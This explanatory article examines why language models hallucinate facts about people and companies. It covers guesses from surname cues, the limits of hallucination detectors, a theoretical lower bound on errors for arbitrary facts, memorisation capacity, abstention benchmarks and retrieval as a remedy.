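If every answer about a person the model hasn't seen counts, a detector has to separate seen people from unseen ones, and a perfect score is possible in principle at any ρ below 1. Confidence is a poor way to separate them when names have strong cues. As in the theorem about kernel regression, the detectors fail partly because the statistics justify the model's confidence.

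If only wrong answers count as errors, there are far fewer of them, but they are harder to detect. At ρ = 0.9, nothing the model has learned separates the 99 strangers whose surname points to the wrong value from the 901 whose surname points to the right one. The best a detector can do is rate every stranger as more suspicious than every known person, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Exceeding this limit would require information about the individual strangers.

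A hallucination is commonly defined as a fluent answer, stated as fact, that is false or has no basis in what the model learned. A correct guess from a surname doesn't fit that definition, because it has a basis in what the model learned. It can still mislead a reader who takes it for a remembered fact about the person.

### Evidence from real questions

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Here they labelled only wrong answers as hallucinations, which avoids the problem of counting correct guesses. They needed a substitute for ρ because no one knows its value for real questions.

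They asked each model every question ten times and took its most common answer. Then they identified the entities in the question and the answer and looked up which Wikipedia articles mention them. They sorted the questions into five groups by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of articles that mention both entities divided by the number that mention at least one.

In groups with more overlap, the models rated their confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently. The detectors also got worse for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, whose internal states the researchers could examine. Most of these detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap.

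Overlap in Wikipedia articles is a weak measure of how strongly a name suggests a value. A person who has never appeared in Wikipedia shares no articles with any country, even if their name strongly suggests one. The measure also depends on how often each entity occurs. If all five articles about a person mention a society that appears in 5,000 articles, the similarity is only 0.001. A high similarity may also mean that the two entities are connected and that the model has learned this connection.

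The paper's own example involves a job description more than a name. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has a similarity of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy. For Adve's name, the figures are 0.0006 and 0.0002. The model may have relied on what is typical of computer scientists, which is a plausible error of the same general kind, but nothing in "Adve" points to the ACM.

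A newer benchmark tests more directly whether associations can override facts that a model knows. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write a description that could fit either of two similar scientists, then add a fact that rules one out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. A model that associates special relativity with Einstein may still choose him.

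Hu and colleagues gave 2,925 such questions to models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families in eight configurations, without web search. When the models had only the candidates' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of the cases where a model erred, it answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately, so knowing the fact does not always prevent this kind of error. But the test uses associations with well-known people, not with parts of unfamiliar names, so the percentages don't measure how often a surname would override a known nationality.

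### Knowledge of names and claims about people

Researchers disagree about whether a guess from a name is an error or a useful inference. Saynova and colleagues call reliance on such heuristics "generally undesirable" in fact prediction because it depends on overgeneralisations, and they consider the resulting answers unreliable. Lu and colleagues propose using these guesses for attributes where they work well and giving a partial answer, such as a range, where they don't. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike treats the ability to guess from names as world knowledge, in this case knowledge of what names mean and which groups have them.

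Much of the disagreement comes from having different uses in mind. If 1,000 new people from the synthetic population share a surname, with ρ = 0.9 and 100 possible birth cities, a model that has learned the pattern can predict that about 901 of them, give or take 19, were born in the surname's city. This estimate for the group is accurate and well founded. It is also knowledge in Dasanaike's sense, because it is a true belief about how a surname and a city are related.

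For any one of the 1,000, the model could say there is about a 90% chance that the person was born in that city. This is also correct, and it may be useful to someone with no other information. But if the model says without qualification that each person was born there, it will be wrong for about 99 of the 1,000, and its answers won't show which. Saynova and colleagues' objection is strongest here, because a reader normally assumes that a source making a claim about one person has some information about that person.

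Asking again doesn't help with a claim inferred from a name. The cue is the same each time, so the model tends to repeat its answer, which then looks reliable. The errors also repeatedly affect the same people, those whose names don't match their circumstances. Someone with a misleading surname may get the wrong label from every system that relies on surnames.

Still, a name can clearly support a confident judgement in some settings, so "unreliable" is too strong as a general description. Dasanaike gave Gemini 3.0 Flash only the names of 131 Indian politicians elected in 2024 to seats reserved for either Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, and it identified the right category for 99.2% of them. Some of this may be recall, since they are public figures.

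Group estimates can also be wrong. They work best for measuring a group's size. Gemini estimated that Yezidis, a small minority in Armenia, were 1.0% of the population, close to the census figure of 1.2%. But it overestimated some large groups, as in Uganda, and comparing groups was harder still, not only for party registration. Only five of Dasanaike's twelve uncertainty intervals for racial gaps in turnout and neighbourhood income contained the true gap. People whose names are unusual for their group may also differ from the rest of the group in other ways, and then the errors don't cancel out.

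A guess can be labelled as an estimate only if the model or its user can identify it as a guess. A researcher who classifies a voter file can label every result as an estimate, because the method relies on names. A chatbot gets questions about famous people, obscure people and strangers, so it would have to distinguish facts it recalls from guesses itself. The experiments with ρ suggest that this is hardest when cues are strong, which is also when guesses are most accurate and most tempting to use.

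### When a range is better than a single value

Based on the company data, Lu and colleagues propose that models answer with a range. They suggest ¥10,000 to ¥100,000 for a fruit shop's registered capital and ¥10 million to ¥1 billion for an investment company's. These ranges contain the true values for all four companies used to illustrate them. But the researchers didn't test how often a model's ranges would contain the true value for other companies, or whether the model could produce such ranges when asked.

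One way to construct a range is to add up the probabilities of neighbouring values until they reach a chosen level. Suppose that, for a new fruit shop, a model gives these probabilities:

| Registered capital | Probability |
|---|---|
| ¥1,000 | 7% |
| ¥10,000 | 45% |
| ¥100,000 | 40% |
| ¥1,000,000 | 8% |

The best single answer would be right 45% of the time, while the range from ¥10,000 to ¥100,000 would be right 85% of the time and still distinguish the shop from an investment company. These numbers are invented, and the 85% would be accurate for a real model only if its probabilities were well calibrated.

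Ranges help because wrong guesses about capital tend to be close to the true value. The same is true of longitude and, to some extent, of nationality, where a wrong guess is often in the right region of the world.

In the synthetic population of Wang and colleagues, answering with a range of cities would hardly help. If a person wasn't born in the city their surname points to, the other 99 cities are equally likely. Adding a second city to the answer would raise its accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.2%, and reaching 95% would take 50 cities. Giving the one likely city with its probability would be much more informative. So the right form for an uncertain answer depends on whether the remaining probability is concentrated near the best guess or spread over all the alternatives.

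Wider ranges are also less useful. "Somewhere in China" would be true of every company in the table, but readers would learn nothing new from it. A fair test would score both how often a range contains the true value and how narrow it is. Exact matching, which Lu and colleagues used to measure generalisation accuracy, would give no credit even to a narrow range that contains the true value.

### Remedies

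Removing the cue's influence is the most direct remedy, but it can make the model much less accurate. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2026) surveys methods for dealing with spurious correlations in machine learning. Some methods of this type train a model to perform well on every subgroup, including the exceptions, or to use only relations that hold across settings. In the synthetic population at ρ = 0.9, a model that ignored surnames would guess correctly for 1% of strangers instead of 90.1%. That loss may be acceptable for a system that shouldn't guess about individuals, but it would make the model useless for estimating groups.

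The case for suppressing the cue is much stronger in summarization, because the article already gives the answer. Ladhak and colleagues tested adapters that roughly halved the errors but slightly lowered the standard score for summary quality, from 36.4 to 35.1. They think changing the pattern of errors across nationalities may require changes to pretraining. *You are grounded!* also reports that further pretraining on different text may reduce the influence of first names. BART and PEGASUS are old models, so these results may not carry over to current ones.

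Better detectors might also help, but they can learn shortcuts of their own. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that much of a leading detector's performance on RAGTruth, a standard dataset, came from a spurious correlation in the data. Once they controlled for this, the detector did no better than a simple linear probe. All the detectors they analysed performed close to random on data unlike their training data.

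*Beyond In-Domain Detection* tries to make hallucination detectors work in subject areas they weren't trained on. Its method continues the conversation after the model's first answer and looks for signs of hallucination in the later turns. A strong surname cue is a different problem, because it can defeat a detector even within a single subject area. If a model gives the same city in every turn because the surname suggests it, the later turns may add little information about whether the answer is true.

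Wang and colleagues call for new methods aimed at these correlations but don't test any. One option is to use the synthetic-name test to detect guesses, by comparing a model's confidence about a person with its confidence about invented people with the same surname. This would help separate memories from guesses but couldn't identify which guesses are wrong.

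## What happens when the name says nothing about the value?

A person's name contains no clue to their birthday, not even a misleading one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

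A birthday is close to an arbitrary fact, one that a model can't predict from the name or from other facts and so has to store or look up. Kalai and colleagues use a strict mathematical definition in which each question has one right answer, drawn at random from equally likely options and independently of all other answers.

Few real attributes are completely arbitrary. A person's first name may suggest the decade they were born in but not the day, and a company's name may suggest the area code of its phone number but not the remaining digits.

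### Eighteen characters

The credit number in the table of Lu and colleagues shows how the two kinds of information can sit in one value. Every Chinese company has such a number, and the national standard GB 32100 sets its layout:

| Characters | What they record | Help from the name |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Registering authority and type of organisation | Often, through the legal form |
| 3–8 | District of registration | Often, through a place word |
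| 9–16 | The organisation's own code | Almost none |
| 17 | Check character for the organisation's code | None without characters 9–16 |
| 18 | Check character for the whole number | None without the other 17 |

The example in the table begins 91110105MA. The 91 stands for an enterprise registered with the market regulator, and 110105 for Beijing's Chaoyang district. Even the organisation's own code, which starts at MA, isn't perfectly random, since MA is typical of companies registered after the numbers came into use in 2015.

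The check characters are calculated from the others. For example, the organisation number in the table, 707414389, has the same form as characters 9 to 17. Multiplying its first eight digits by 3, 7, 9, 10, 5, 8, 4 and 2 and adding the results gives 189, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. Subtracting 2 from 11 gives the last digit, 9. Check characters therefore add no uncertainty once the rest of the number is known, but they are no easier to guess from the name than the digits they depend on.

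For Zhangjiajie Changtu Construction, a good predictor could be almost sure that the credit number starts with 914308, because 4308 is the code for Zhangjiajie. Suppose it also has a 50% chance of picking the right district within the city, and that the company's own code is eight random digits. Even if it works out both check characters correctly, its chance of getting the whole number right is 0.5 × 1/100,000,000, or one in 200 million. It would get about eight of the 18 characters right on average. But exact matching gives no credit for a partly correct number, so accuracy on the credit numbers of held-out companies should be practically zero, however well a model has learned the district codes.

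### Why more companies don't help

Companies with "Zhangjiajie" in their names are usually in the same district, so each new one is further evidence about the next. Their codes have nothing in common, and if codes are unique, a model can learn from other companies only which codes are already taken.

The difference is large. Suppose one company in 10,000 has a certain place word in its name, and that there are 100 million possible codes:

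| Companies in the training data | Chance that the place word has occurred | Chance of guessing a new company's code |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 99,999,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 99,990,000 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 99,900,000 |
| 10 million | Practically 100% | 1 in 90,000,000 |

After training on 100,000 companies, the model has almost certainly seen the place word and can start to learn its district. Training on ten million companies, as many as in the whole table, barely changes the odds for the code. A bigger model wouldn't change them either, because the information isn't in the training data.

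Whether a fact is arbitrary also depends on what other information the predictor has. If an office issued codes in strict order, a company's registration date would narrow down its code considerably, and other companies' dates and codes would be useful training data. The code would still be arbitrary for a predictor given only the name.

### What storage costs

A model can still reproduce arbitrary facts about the entities in its training data, but storing them takes parameters. To measure how many, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on fictional people whose names were independent of their attributes. They also drew the attributes independently of one another, except that each person worked in the city where their employer was headquartered.

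A birth date in their data has 12 possible months, 28 days and 200 years, or 67,200 combinations. Storing one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, which is about eight parameters at their rate of two bits per parameter. All of a person's attributes together take 47.6 bits, or about 24 parameters. The working city adds no bits because the employer determines it. Storing the eight random digits of a company's own code would take 26.6 bits, or about 13 parameters. Storing these digits, which are one part of one attribute, for all 10 million companies in the table would take about 133 million parameters.

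A model stores two bits per parameter only when it sees each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, the rate falls to one bit per parameter, and a birth date takes 16 parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that at two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain.

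Lu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They trained models on facts from Wikidata and found that capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Extrapolating from this, they estimate that memorising all 15 billion triples in Wikidata would take a model with a trillion parameters, not counting its token vectors, and 100 passes through the data. They conclude that storing all public facts in a language model is almost implausible.

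Lu and colleagues' estimate is about 67 parameters per triple, compared with eight or 16 for a birth date. Part of the gap probably arises because many Wikidata facts have another entity as their value, and picking one entity out of 100 million takes 26.6 bits. Lu and colleagues also replaced Wikidata's unique identifiers with ordinary names, so two people called John Smith could have different birthplaces, which no model could reproduce from the name alone.

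The estimate is also a long extrapolation. Their largest model had 308 million parameters outside its token vectors, and the estimate is more than 3,000 times that. A model of that size no longer looks implausible, since Qwen3.8-2.4T, which Dasanaike tested on voters' names, has more than twice as many parameters as the estimate, judging by its name. The repetition is a bigger obstacle, because a hundred passes through 15 billion triples is 1.5 trillion training examples, in addition to everything else a model has to learn.

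### When there are more facts than room

Both estimates describe models that have enough capacity to store their facts. Research from 2026 found that when the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, the model gets fewer of them right than its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse when a few facts are very common and most are rare, as in ordinary text.

A model can waste capacity by storing partial information about many facts. Suppose it has 800 bits available for 100 birth dates of 16 bits each. If it stores 50 dates completely, it gets those 50 right. If it instead stores half of the information about every date, it narrows each one down to about 256 possibilities and gets fewer than one of the 100 right on average. The average log loss is eight bits per date in both cases, so training to minimise this loss does not favour storing 50 complete dates.

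As a remedy, the same research tested training on fewer facts, chosen using the training loss, and evening out how often each one occurs. A 110-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained this way memorised 1.3 times as many facts from Wikipedia as it did with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset. But the smaller model isn't trained on the facts left out, so it can only guess at them.

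### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that some guessing of this kind follows from ordinary pretraining, even if the model has unlimited capacity and the training text contains no false statements. Their bound depends on the singleton rate, s, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N.

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much is missing from the training data. Alan Turing worked out that if 20% of the items in a sample have turned up only once, then about 20% of the items still to come will be new. Similarly, finding people whose birthdays appear in only one obituary suggests that many other people's birthdays appear nowhere. The bound therefore concerns facts that never appeared, not those that appeared once, which a large enough model could memorise.

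For arbitrary facts, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N allows for chance in the sample. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model and the training text give to answers whose probability under the model is above a fixed threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the model's loss.

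Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts occur once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure is a good approximation only for large datasets. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.0% for 100 million training examples and 7.7% for one million, but no useful minimum for 100,000. They also show that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, so the bound can't be much improved for large datasets.

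The theorem assumes that answers are random and independent, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions come up as often in the test as in training. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without questions or the option of not answering, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It similarly assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. According to *Innovation* (2026), they also considered a weaker condition that allows these probabilities to differ from their average by up to a fixed factor.

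### What a cue changes

Names with cues break the assumption that answers are independent, because what the model has learned about one person named Ceccaldi is then evidence about another. The model can therefore guess some of the missing facts.

We can use the synthetic surnames of Wang and colleagues to estimate the size of the effect. Suppose 20% of the questions concern people absent from training, and there are 100 possible birthplaces. If surnames carry no information, a model that answers every question gets about 99% of these people wrong, which adds 19.8 percentage points to its error rate. At ρ = 0.9, always choosing the surname's city gets 9.9% of them wrong and adds 2.0 points. A pretrained model that instead picks cities in proportion to their probability sometimes picks an unlikely one, so it gets 18.8% wrong, which adds 3.8 points.

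Weaker cues make much less difference. If a first name narrowed a birth date from 200 years down to 20, it would save the model 3.3 of the 16 bits it needs to store the date. But 6,720 dates would remain, and a guess would still almost always be wrong. The bound therefore applies almost unchanged to attributes that are only partly predictable, as long as an answer counts as correct only when the whole value is right.

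### Why "I don't know" escapes the bound

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. Such a model doesn't contradict the theorem, because the training text contains answers to many questions, so the model is badly calibrated and its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues also describe a less trivial case, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. They conclude that errors of this kind are inevitable only for models with no training after pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, although Wang and colleagues found that such training works less well when surnames are strong cues.

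Most tests discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining.

They propose telling the model what confidence is required. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of −0.99, while a birthplace guessed from a surname at ρ = 0.9 has an expected score of 0.80. A rule like this would discourage guesses about arbitrary facts while still allowing good guesses from names, provided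 the model can estimate how likely it is to be right.

### Do current models abstain?

Jung and Gonen (2026) built *PHANTOMBENCH*, a set of 62,411 invented terms and entities such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They combined pieces of real names and terms, keeping only combinations that never occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, when it originated or took place, and where.

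Their hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model didn't abstain. These are some of the results for a sample of about 1,000 entities:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
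| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

GPT-OSS usually recognised that an entity didn't exist when asked whether it existed, but it answered four out of five questions about where the same entities were. Models seem more likely to answer when the question assumes that the entity exists. Larger and newer models were not always more cautious. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 answered 16.1% of the "where" questions, while the 32-billion-parameter version answered 43.1%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than its predecessor in every column.

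Llama's low rates have a drawback, because the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 responses in which a model had abstained and found that 11 contained a false claim about something related.

Tests with invented names matter mainly if models treat obscure real names similarly. Jung and Gonen compared the two across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset. Abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare real concepts and 0.31 with those for common ones. The results are therefore probably some guide to how models handle obscure real entities, for which most facts are missing or weakly stored.

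The newest model in these tests was Gemini 3.6 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that tests AI models, covers later ones, with real factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its hallucination rate is also defined differently, as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that answered 75% of questions correctly and had a rate of 59% would be wrong on about 15% of all questions.

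The leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Google had released both only to selected users when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared in October.

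Knowing more doesn't make a model guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2, while LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Developers can evidently train models to abstain, but they have limited reason to if rankings reward correct answers. The index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucinations, which partly does what Kalai and colleagues ask for.

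### Guesses from names in these tests

Neither benchmark shows how many of the guesses came from names. "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" clearly suggests a place but no date, so a model that places the festival in Melbourne is predicting from the name, while one that dates it to 1997 is making the date up. PhantomBench counts both answers as hallucinations, but it would count a response as abstaining if the model took the name apart and offered a tentative interpretation.

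In the table, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered "where" questions about twice as often as "when" questions, probably because of something about the questions themselves rather than cues in the names. The model did the same for invented technical terms, answering 27.1% of "where" questions and 14.1% of "when" questions, even though a term like "levamisole dermatitis" gives no hint of a place.

The Artificial Analysis test counts a lucky guess from a name as a correct answer and excludes it from the hallucination rate. If two models guessed equally often, the one that made better use of names would give fewer wrong answers. To separate guesses informed by the name from other guesses, a benchmark could pair invented names that contain a cue with similar names that don't, then ask for one attribute the cue is relevant to and one that is arbitrary.

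### Where arbitrary facts can come from

A model can learn an arbitrary fact if the fact appears often enough in training. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, models could hardly memorise facts accurately in fewer than 35 passes, whereas pretraining often uses each text only once. Famous facts are still repeated, because many texts mention them. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong.

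Less famous facts are harder to store when the training data contains a lot of other text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much useless text, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times could store only a twentieth as much of the useful information as it could without the useless text. With 1,000 exposures, the loss shrank to a factor of 1.3. Putting a special token in front of every useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of two.

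A model can also lose facts it has memorised. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 credit numbers, and it memorised 30.7% of them. After they trained it further on the names of 200,000 legal representatives, it couldn't reproduce any of the credit numbers. They suggest spreading each type of fact evenly throughout training.

If a company isn't in the training data, the model has no memorized credit number to repeat, so the number has to come from outside the model. Lu and colleagues recommend retrieval, in which a program searches a database or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt. The company's own entry in the official register can then supply the number, which can't be worked out from the entries of 10 million other companies.

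Retrieval also helps models abstain. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often recognised when a concept was invented, probably because the search found nothing. They expect search to help less with rare terms that bring up a few loosely related pages, and in languages with less material online. Some hospitals and government agencies also can't let a model search the web.

The last two characters of a credit number are check characters, which allow a partial check on the answer. If a model made up a number and chose these two characters at random, both would be right only about once in 340 attempts, so a simple program could reject nearly all such made-up numbers. A real number that belongs to a different company would pass, however, so the search still has to find the right Changtu Construction.
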